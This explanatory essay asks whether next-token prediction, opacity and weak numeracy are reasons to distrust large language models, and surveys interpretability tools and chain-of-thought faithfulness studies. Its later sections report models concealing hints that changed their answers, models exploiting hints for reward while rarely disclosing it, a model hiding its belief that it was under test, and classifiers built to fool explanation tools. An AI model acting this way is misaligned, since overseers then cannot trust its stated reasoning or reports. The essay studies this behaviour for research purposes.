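# Unexplained outputs and weak numerical and abstract reasoning in large language models as reasons for distrust

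## What is the worry, and what are its parts?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text, one piece at a time, from a large collection of writing. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, then build it into products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since about 2021 critics have argued that the way LLMs produce text is a reason to distrust them. These critics say that a machine that predicts the next piece of text gives no reasons for its answers, has no explicit model behind them, and is poor with numbers and abstract patterns. They conclude that people shouldn't rely on it where errors matter.

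Critics have in mind cases like the following. An analyst gives a language model a table showing that a company's revenue was $80 million in 2024 and $92 million in 2025, and asks how much revenue grew. The model answers "13.0%" and confidently explains that it took the $12 million increase as a share of the starting year's revenue. The right answer is 15%, since 12/80 = 0.15. The model may have divided by the 2025 revenue instead, since 12/92 is about 13.0%, but that is a guess made without seeing how the model computed the answer. The explanation describes the correct method and would read the same if the answer were right.

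The argument has four premises:

1. The answer is a sample from statistics that the model learned from text.
2. So no reason stands behind the answer, and no explicit model of the thing it describes.
3. Answers produced this way are often wrong about numbers and abstract patterns.
4. Nobody should trust a system that is both unexplained and unreliable where errors are costly.

If all four hold, the analyst shouldn't put the model's growth figure in a filing without recalculating it, and a hospital should be even more cautious.

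Each premise can be true or false independently of the others. A model could sample every word from learned statistics and still get every percentage right, in which case premise 1 would be true and premise 3 false. A spreadsheet with a mistyped formula is unreliable, but anyone can click on the cell and see why. The "so" in premise 2 marks an inference, which may be a bad one even if the premise is true on other grounds. "Without a model" also has several senses, which need separate evidence. Premise 4 is a judgement about risk, and it covers only systems that are both unexplained and unreliable. Someone who would reject an unexplained system that never made mistakes needs a stronger premise.

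### How scores become text

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token can be a whole word, such as "apple", or a piece of one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". Long numbers usually break into groups of digits, which matters for arithmetic. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training starts. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) puts its typical size at around 100,000.

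A model assigns a probability to a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by multiplying the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over texts, including the writings of an imaginary accountant who never got a percentage wrong. As *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) puts it, generating a document one token at a time is statistically equivalent to generating the whole document. So the token-by-token format alone does not limit how good the text can be. The quality depends on how well the network estimates each conditional probability, and on the computation it uses to do so.

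For each step the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Take the analyst's question again, and suppose the reply so far runs "Revenue grew by". Pretend that only three tokens can come next, with these made-up scores:

| Next token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability |
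|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 55% |
| 13 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 33% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 12% |

Ordinary software around the network then picks a token. If it draws at random from these probabilities, the analyst gets a wrong number 45% of the time. If it always takes the likeliest token (greedy decoding), the analyst gets 15 every time. Other settings fall in between. For example, dividing all the scores by a "temperature" of 0.5 before the softmax raises the chance of 15 to about 71%. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses this difference between the distribution a model has learned and the samples a decoding rule takes from it.

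Random sampling explains why the same question can get different answers on different days, but a consistent error has to come from the scores. Sampling explains the wrong answer here only because of this particular set of scores. If the scores of 15 and 13 were swapped, greedy decoding would return 13 every time.

Each output token becomes part of the text, and the network then computes new scores for the next position. This is awkward when the number comes before its justification, because the network generates every word of the justification with "13" already in the text.

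The scores come from training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the network processes a huge body of documents, and an algorithm adjusts its internal weights to reduce the loss

$$L=-\sum_{t}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The loss is small when the network gave high probability to the token that came next. In the toy case, a document that continues with 15 yields a loss of 0.60 at that position, and one that continues with 13 yields 1.10. If the document contains the denominator mistake and continues with 13, training raises the probability of 13, because the loss depends on what the document says and not on whether the arithmetic is right. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) makes a similar point about facts. Someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" into a bare model is really asking which words are likely to follow that phrase in the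 vast public stock of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a likely continuation that also happens to be true.

### What later training changes

Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), shows how a model behaves when its training stops at text prediction. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the pretrained version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It continued the text in the style of a history textbook, with an invented president who resigned under fire. When Piper added a request for iambic pentameter, it produced more invented history, because a pure text predictor treats a request as more text to continue. A model with instruction training produced some clumsy verse naming the correct president, Rutherford B. Hayes. The contrast is a bit unfair because, as Piper admits, GPT-2 is a very weak predictor by current standards,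 but the two models still differ in kind.

Instruction training uses pairs of instructions and good responses. Developers then often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and their preferences become a reward signal. Lin stresses that both steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they can't be removed like a filter to leave a neutral model.

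For problems with checkable answers, developers can reward correctness directly. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies the simplest version, where each complete response receives a reward of 1 or 0. In one of the algorithms it covers, the model generates many responses, a filter removes those with reward 0, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. For the growth question, the filter would keep a response ending in 15 and remove one ending in 13, no matter how often either number appears in human documents.

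Most training of this sort is combined with written reasoning, also called chain of thought, which is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is one that has learned through reinforcement learning to write long reasoning first. This can help because, as the next-token equation shows, once the model has written "12/80", every later probability depends partly on it. The training stages have also started to overlap. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes reasoning before each prediction about ordinary text and earns a reward if its predicted token matches the real one.

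A commenter under Piper's column objected that a current LLM is "just" a next-token predictor at every stage, and that later training only shifts the distribution. This is correct as a description of the output format, since today's models still produce a probability for each possible next token and software still picks one. But the phrase leaves out the source of those probabilities, which now includes human ratings and graded answers as well as text. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) challenges the word "just" differently. If the most reductive description were always the best, we could say that the model only crunches numbers. That would leave out the fact that its training objective is about tokens, and the paper argues that describing the model only in terms of tokens leaves something out too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*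 (2026), Scott Alexander draws an analogy with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, even though people doing a maths problem aren't thinking about either.

Premise 1 still holds, with an amendment. The answer is a sample from a learned distribution, but models now learn that distribution from rewards for right answers as well as from text. This reward training could in principle remove the errors left by pretraining, so getting from premise 1 to premise 3 requires evidence of how current models perform.

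A product can also perform differently from the model inside it because of its harness, the software that determines what the model remembers, which tools it has and how it acts. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A claim that "LLMs can't do X" should therefore specify which harness the model had.

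### Explanations, numbers and patterns

In premise 2, an explanation is an account of why a system gave one answer rather than another, which a person can use to predict or check the system's behaviour. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. The analyst received what sounded like an explanation, but it can't have been entirely faithful, because the method it described gives 15%.

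Interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations, with the aim of describing them in terms that people understand. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, note that some researchers treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, while others use "explainability" only for secondary methods that account for particular outputs. They define trust as the willingness of users to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. Premise 4 instead concerns whether the system deserves that trust. A smooth but unfaithful explanation can easily increase users' trust without making the system more deserving of it.

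Numeracy means reading, comparing, counting and calculating with numbers. It is a separate skill from proving theorems or solving advanced problems, and a system can be good at one and inconsistent at the other. Abstract reasoning means finding a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case that looks different. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey, reports that even advanced models struggle with abstract reasoning. It cites work that attributes this partly to the next-token objective, on the grounds that it favours completing statistical patterns over deliberate reasoning. If that's right, what premise 1 describes helps to cause what premise 3 describes. The two premises are still separate claims, since a model could have that objective without failing this way, or fail for some other reason.

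### Where the argument comes from

Next-token prediction dates back to Claude Shannon's work in 1951, according to *RLP* (2025), a paper on training methods. The best-known statement of the worry about it is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues discuss models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. They argue that the training data contain only the form of language and give no access to meaning, so the resulting text has no communicative intent or "model of the world" behind it. In their view, readers supply the coherence, because people automatically interpret fluent language as if someone meant it. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine.

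That covers premises 1 and 2. The passage was mostly a warning about bias and misled readers, not arithmetic. It also describes systems from before instruction training and reasoning models became standard, so anyone quoting it against a model from 2026 needs to show that it still applies, which people often fail to do.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) combines all four premises. Doug Lenat had spent decades on Cyc, a system that stores common-sense knowledge as logical statements and draws conclusions from them, and Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of purely neural approaches. They argued that developers train LLMs to be plausible but not necessarily correct. Their examples included a medical reference that ChatGPT made up, and its reply that there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during the play, just after it had stated that he kills himself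 at the end. These anecdotes about mid-2023 chatbots give little information about error rates, even for that time.

The more durable part is a list of 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. The first is explanation. Someone should be able to keep asking "why is that?" until the answers reach basic principles or given facts, with a known source for each piece of evidence. Lenat and Marcus concede that people rarely hold each other to this standard, but think it appropriate for decisions about health or money. The second is deduction, which includes simple arithmetic, such as knowing that when someone walks into a room with four people, there are now five people in it.

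Their remedy was a hybrid in which an LLM would handle language and a symbolic system like Cyc would handle inference and checking. They acknowledged problems with both parts. When GPT-3 translated a question about touching a blue object into Cyc's logical language, the output looked impressive, but the Cyc team noticed that it had the date touching the object. Cyc's general theorem prover was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out, so the team quietly switched it off and relied on over a thousand specialised reasoners.

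Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, took up the same list and proposed pairing LLMs with a simpler, open-source system called s(CASP). It is a logic-programming system that answers a query by constructing a proof, which also serves as the explanation. In some of their applications, an LLM translates ordinary language into logical statements and s(CASP) does the reasoning. They point out that when an LLM is asked why it gave an answer, its reply may justify a different answer or itself be fabricated.

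A proof gives a much firmer explanation, but it covers only the steps after translation. Suppose the LLM translates the analyst's question into a growth rule with 2025 revenue in the denominator. The logic system will then derive 13.0% through valid steps. The number is still wrong, but the analyst can now read the rule and find the mistake.

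## Why does next-token generation leave an answer unexplained?

Rules that people can read and correct are common outside logic programming. Many lenders decide on loans with a scorecard, which gives each fact about an applicant a fixed number of points. Here is a made-up scorecard for an applicant who needs 50 points:

| Input | Applicant's value | Points per unit | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, in thousands of dollars | 42 | 1 | 42 |
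| Years in current job | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Total | | | 44 |

The lender declines the loan because the applicant is six points short, and anyone with the card can work this out. Without the missed payment, the total would be 54 and the lender would approve. Either an extra $6,000 of income or three more years in the job would also be enough. The card applies to new applicants as well, since a missed payment takes ten points off anyone's total.

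Now suppose the lender pastes the same application into an LLM, which replies "Decline". An engineer can record the whole computation, including every weight, every multiplication and the random number used to pick the token. For a model that uses 70 billion weights per token, that is roughly 70 billion multiplications for one word. The record is complete enough that anyone who repeats the arithmetic will get "Decline" again, but no line in it is labelled "missed payment". The applicant can't tell from it what to change, and the lender would have to run the model again to predict the next decision.

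Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, contrasts LLMs with models that people can read before running them, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree. What people read in these models determines the models' behaviour on every input. With an LLM, outside tools reconstruct something readable only after the model has produced its output.

Scorecards are statistical too, though. Lenders usually set the points by fitting a formula to past borrowers' records, and the card doesn't explain why a year in a job should be worth two points. So the inference in premise 2 doesn't follow as it stands, because a system can take its answers from learned statistics and still be easy to explain. LLMs are hard to explain because they have billions of weights and nobody has named the quantities they compute between input and output.

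### What a token's probability measures

If the model gives "Decline" a probability of 90%, that is its estimate of how likely the word is to come next. It doesn't measure how strong the case for declining is or how likely the borrower is to default. The probability also depends on wording. If the model gives 50% to "Decline" and 40% to "Reject", neither word looks very certain, although both mean the same verdict.

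These probabilities can still be a useful warning sign. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that later training made the match worse. But even if a 90% probability were perfectly calibrated, the lender would learn only that nine in ten such answers are right, not which fact about this applicant led to this answer.

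### Attribution, attention and probes

Feature attribution is an attempt to recover something like the points column of the scorecard. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many copies of the application with random words missing and records the probability of "Decline" for each. It then fits a linear formula to these probabilities, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients work like scorecard points, but only for this application and close variants of it.

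That scorecard may be wrong for texts that differ more from the original, and because the copies are random, two runs can give different coefficients. The copies are also unlike anything a lender would submit. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues exploited this by building classifiers that discriminated on real data but switched to a harmless rule when they detected artificial copies. The explanations then pointed to the harmless features.

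Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average change in output from adding feature $i$, over every order in which the features could arrive. Suppose the probability of "Decline" is 0.2 with neither of two facts in the prompt, 0.5 with only the missed payment, 0.3 with only a short job history, and 0.9 with both. Then

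$$\phi_{\text{payment}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.2)+(0.9-0.3)\bigr]=0.45$$

$$\phi_{\text{job}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.3-0.2)+(0.9-0.5)\bigr]=0.25$$

The two credits add up to 0.7, which is the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. But 0.3 of that rise appears only when both facts are present, and the formula splits it evenly, so a reader who sees only 0.45 and 0.25 can't tell that the combination mattered. The credits also depend on how a fact is removed, because deleting a sentence and replacing it with a neutral one can give different values of $v$. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so thirty words would need over a billion runs. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample.

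According to *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), existing attribution methods miss some of the prompt's influence on longer replies because they assume that each generated token depends only on the prompt. If the model writes a sentence about the missed payment before it writes "Decline", these methods don't count the influence that passes through that sentence. The paper's own method, CAGE, also follows influence through earlier output, and its attributions were more faithful and complete across the models and datasets tested.

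Attention weights are cheaper, because the model computes them anyway. Attention layers move information between tokens. For each token the network computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the standard formula for the layer's output, where $d_q$ is the length of a query:

$$Z=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

Each token's output is a weighted average of values, with weights from a softmax. If the position just before "Decline" puts 60% of its weight on "missed", the model appears to have based its decision on that word.

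Jain and Wallace disputed this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that substituting very different weights often produced nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one, and that weights swapped in afterwards are not weights the model has learned to use. Both papers mainly studied small recurrent networks. In an LLM with dozens of layers, the vector at the position of "missed" already contains information from other words, so a high weight there doesn't necessarily show that the missed payment mattered. It seems safest to treat attention as a record of where information could have come from.

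The lender can also delete the missed payment from the prompt and run the model again. If the verdict changes, the missed payment mattered. This test requires no knowledge of the network and is the closest equivalent to the scorecard's "without the missed payment you'd have 54". But the edit can change the tone or length of the text too, and random sampling means that each version needs several runs. An unchanged verdict is hard to interpret, because if the missed payment and the short job history are each enough for a refusal, deleting only one changes nothing. Each test also covers only the edit that someone thought to try, whereas the scorecard shows every change that would reverse the decision.

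A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The simplest kind calculates $p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers might train one to tell whether an applicant missed a payment. If it succeeds on new applications, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A strong enough probe can also learn the task by itself, as Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 by training probes to predict labels they had assigned to words at random. Yang cites work by Basu and colleagues (2026) that found a large gap between the information in a model's activations and the model's output, which interventions didn't reliably close.

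### Splitting activations into features

A more ambitious approach is to find the missing labels for the quantities in between. Individual neurons are hard to label because many respond to things that seem unrelated. A common theory, called superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a second network that takes an activation vector $h$ and rewrites it as a much longer list of features $f$, then reconstructs the original from the list:

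$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$, which penalises both reconstruction errors and active features, so only a few features are active on any one token. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The names given to features can be misleading. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completes with the word "during". Using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, they looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a real "say 'during'" feature would be, and found none. They also describe features that leave out cases their names would cover, like one for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Even in simple addition,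 where they could check every input, they found that they had mislabelled features by relying on example texts.

### Tracing influence between features

Attribution graphs connect the features. Ameisen and colleagues first trained a replacement for the model's neuron layers, built out of up to 30 million features. For a given prompt they kept attention weights at the values the real model had computed, and added an "error node" wherever the replacement's output differed from the original's. With attention fixed, the influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is a simple product,

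$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of these products. So each feature works like a small scorecard, although it is valid only for this prompt.

The full graph can have millions of connections. An algorithm removes the less influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

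Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of the model's computation had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", alongside a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing the intermediate step changed the answer as predicted, which is much better evidence than a probe could give.

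The two papers also report how much the method leaves out:

| Measure | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which graphs gave satisfying insight | About 25% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Test prompts on which the replacement chose the same next token | 50% | 18-layer research model |
| Error in reconstructing the neuron layers' output | 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Error in reconstructing the neuron layers' output | 11.5% | 18-layer research model |

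The 25% is a rough personal judgement, and Lindsey and colleagues add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The 50% is probably a bit harsh because the test left out tokens that were easy for the model.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature marking B as the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention, which the method holds fixed. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, adds attention to the graphs but lists many open questions about it. The graphs can also leave gaps on strange inputs, where people most want an explanation. In one case, the model refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, but nearly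 all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source.

The replacement model may also compute the same output differently from the real model. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

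### Is the opacity shrinking?

Defenders of LLMs can reply that opacity is a matter of degree and that interpretability tools are improving quickly. Work from 2026 provides a good deal of evidence for this. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated the grouping of features, a slow step previously done by hand. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, their pipeline found the intermediate step 97 times.

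In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used these descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards only the reconstruction, so it doesn't directly ensure that the descriptions are true. The team confirmed its findings with other methods.

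*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neurons were readable all along and that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence for superposition. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". This combination looks arbitrary unless you have watched it develop. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles) in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, have one main job. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

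Two groups followed with measurements in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-written by Cammarata, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, though an average like this could hide serious damage to a rare skill. Automated agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The test used random text for comparison, which makes the task easier. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

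Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. But in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once about 1% of the time or less.

These results somewhat weaken Yang's argument that making an LLM readable throughout would take too much capacity because it has to pack in far more concepts than it has dimensions. If Cammarata is right, much of that packing doesn't happen. Newsroom America's report on the essay (October 2026) cites two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, though it's not clear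 what units he is using. Hilton and Cammarata could still both be roughly right, because researchers could label most of the neurons without knowing how they combine to produce an answer.

The largest teams have meanwhile become less ambitious about complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described moving from full reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards monitoring models and investigating incidents of bad behaviour. Both teams still look inside models, but monitoring doesn't require a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried detecting harmful text with neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search.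 The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A lender who only wanted to catch bad decisions might reasonably choose a classifier.

Even with better tools, an explanation that holds for some inputs may not hold for new ones. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and say they can't guarantee that it operates in others. The result for 97 of 100 capitals is somewhat more reassuring, but all of those prompts follow one simple pattern.

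Suppose the lender wants to be sure that an applicant's postcode never affects the decision. The scorecard guarantees this because it has no input for postcodes, but the text given to the LLM includes the postcode. The lender could trace 500 randomly chosen refusals, and if the postcode played no part in any of them, it could be about 95% confident that the postcode plays a part in fewer than 0.6% of all refusals. This assumes that future applications resemble the sample and that tracing would detect the postcode's influence every time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, attribution graphs gave no satisfying insight on about three-quarters of prompts.

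## Does the reasoning a model writes down explain its answer?

A lender that can't trace most of a model's refusals may find it easier to ask the model for its reasons. The reply might be that the applicant's income is adequate and their job is stable, but a missed payment in the past two years suggests a risk of default. This seems to provide the explanation missing from the record of 70 billion multiplications, and many researchers treat it that way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which disputes this view, found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems present written reasoning as a way to interpret a model.

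### Why writing the steps helps

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in a row before it has to output a token. Suppose the analyst's company starts with revenue of $80 million, grows by 15% and then shrinks by 10%. To give the final figure immediately, the network has to work out 80 × 1.15 × 0.9 in one pass through its layers. If it first writes "80 × 1.15 = 92", later passes can use the 92 and only have to work out 92 × 0.9 = 82.8.

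Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the written reasoning and $a$ the answer. Then

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,c)$$

The last term contains $x$ as well as $c$, so the network can use something in the question that the reasoning never mentions.

Ordinary training doesn't require a model's written reasoning to describe how it computed its answer. Pretraining makes the reasoning resemble what people write, and rewards for correct answers favour whatever text tends to come before them. The model's description can therefore be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the addition method taught in school after adding in a different way.

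### Planting a hint

Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to compare with its written ones. Researchers get around this by planting a reason themselves. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
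4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues established this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. In another, the user suggested an answer. The biased prompts lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The team read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

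Those models predate reasoning models, whose longer written reasoning might have been more accurate about how they reached their answers. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space probably didn't cause the omissions. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

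It's hard to know how much weight to put on the exact rates. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Young then scored the reasoning in two ways. One used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, and the other used a keyword search, with a panel of three other models for unclear cases. Here are five of the models:

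| Model | Reasoning disclosed the hint, by keywords and panel | By Claude's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh of the 12 by the other. DeepSeek-R1 scores far above the 39% that Anthropic reported. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous, and the model may have changed since. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model. Still, the studies all found that models leave out some of the hints that changed their answers.

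Many users never see the reasoning, because they read only the final reply or the developer shows only a summary. In Young's data, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also found that the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer omitted it in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. A short justification attached to an answer is thus much worse evidence of what influenced the answer than the full reasoning is.

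### Incomplete or false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests confuse leaving out a hint with giving a false account. An account can omit a reason and still be true. For example, if a lender says it refused a loan because of a missed payment, that can be true even if a short job history also counted.

Their best evidence comes from moving the reasoning. They took reasoning $c_h$ that a model wrote when it had a hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and put it under the original question without the hint. They then measured the change in the probability $p_h$ of the hinted answer, compared with the model's ordinary reasoning $c$:

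$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\bigr]$$

With the professor hint, this was above zero for all three small models in the main experiment. The text carried part of the hint's effect, so it wasn't only a justification added afterwards.

They also sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. This is less convincing because a 13% chance on each attempt would produce the same figure, and most users read only one response. For hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts barely raised the small models' chance of mentioning the hint.

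Whether a model's written reasoning is incomplete or false matters less to someone who wants to rule out a factor. A lender can't use true but incomplete reasoning to show that postcodes never affect its decisions, because postcodes may be among the factors left out.

### Does the answer follow from the text?

Another test changes the model's reasoning instead of the question. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) had OpenAI's o3 model write a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. They inserted this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if that model had written it, and let the model continue.

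For the analyst's growth question, the insertion might be "The increase is 12 and revenue is 92, so growth is 13.0%." A model that continues from this sentence and answers 13% passes the test even though the answer is wrong, because the answer follows from its reasoning. A model fails if it answers 15% without pointing out the mistake, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction.

A model passes if it meets two conditions. First, both with and without the inserted argument, its reasoning, explanation and answer must agree, or the model must identify the reason for any change between them. Second, the inserted argument must change either the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. The researchers counted only cases where that argument contradicted the model's original reasoning.

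Twelve open-weight models from 2025 failed the faithfulness test 49.7% of the time overall. Their pass rate was 70% on legal problems and 58% on problems about tables, but only 28% in mathematics and 24% in programming. Larger models weren't consistently more faithful, and accuracy was a poor predictor of faithfulness.

The low score in mathematics partly reflects models silently correcting errors, which is better than repeating them. The formula also seems to count it as a failure when a model openly rejects the inserted argument and returns to its original answer, because neither conclusion has changed. Still, Han and colleagues found that most failures came from contradictions within the output, which are a problem for anyone trying to follow the steps. The 49.7% doesn't measure the share of everyday answers with misleading reasoning, because nobody inserts errors in everyday use.

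Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. These are only two small models, but the result makes sense if the rewards depend mainly on the format and the final answer.

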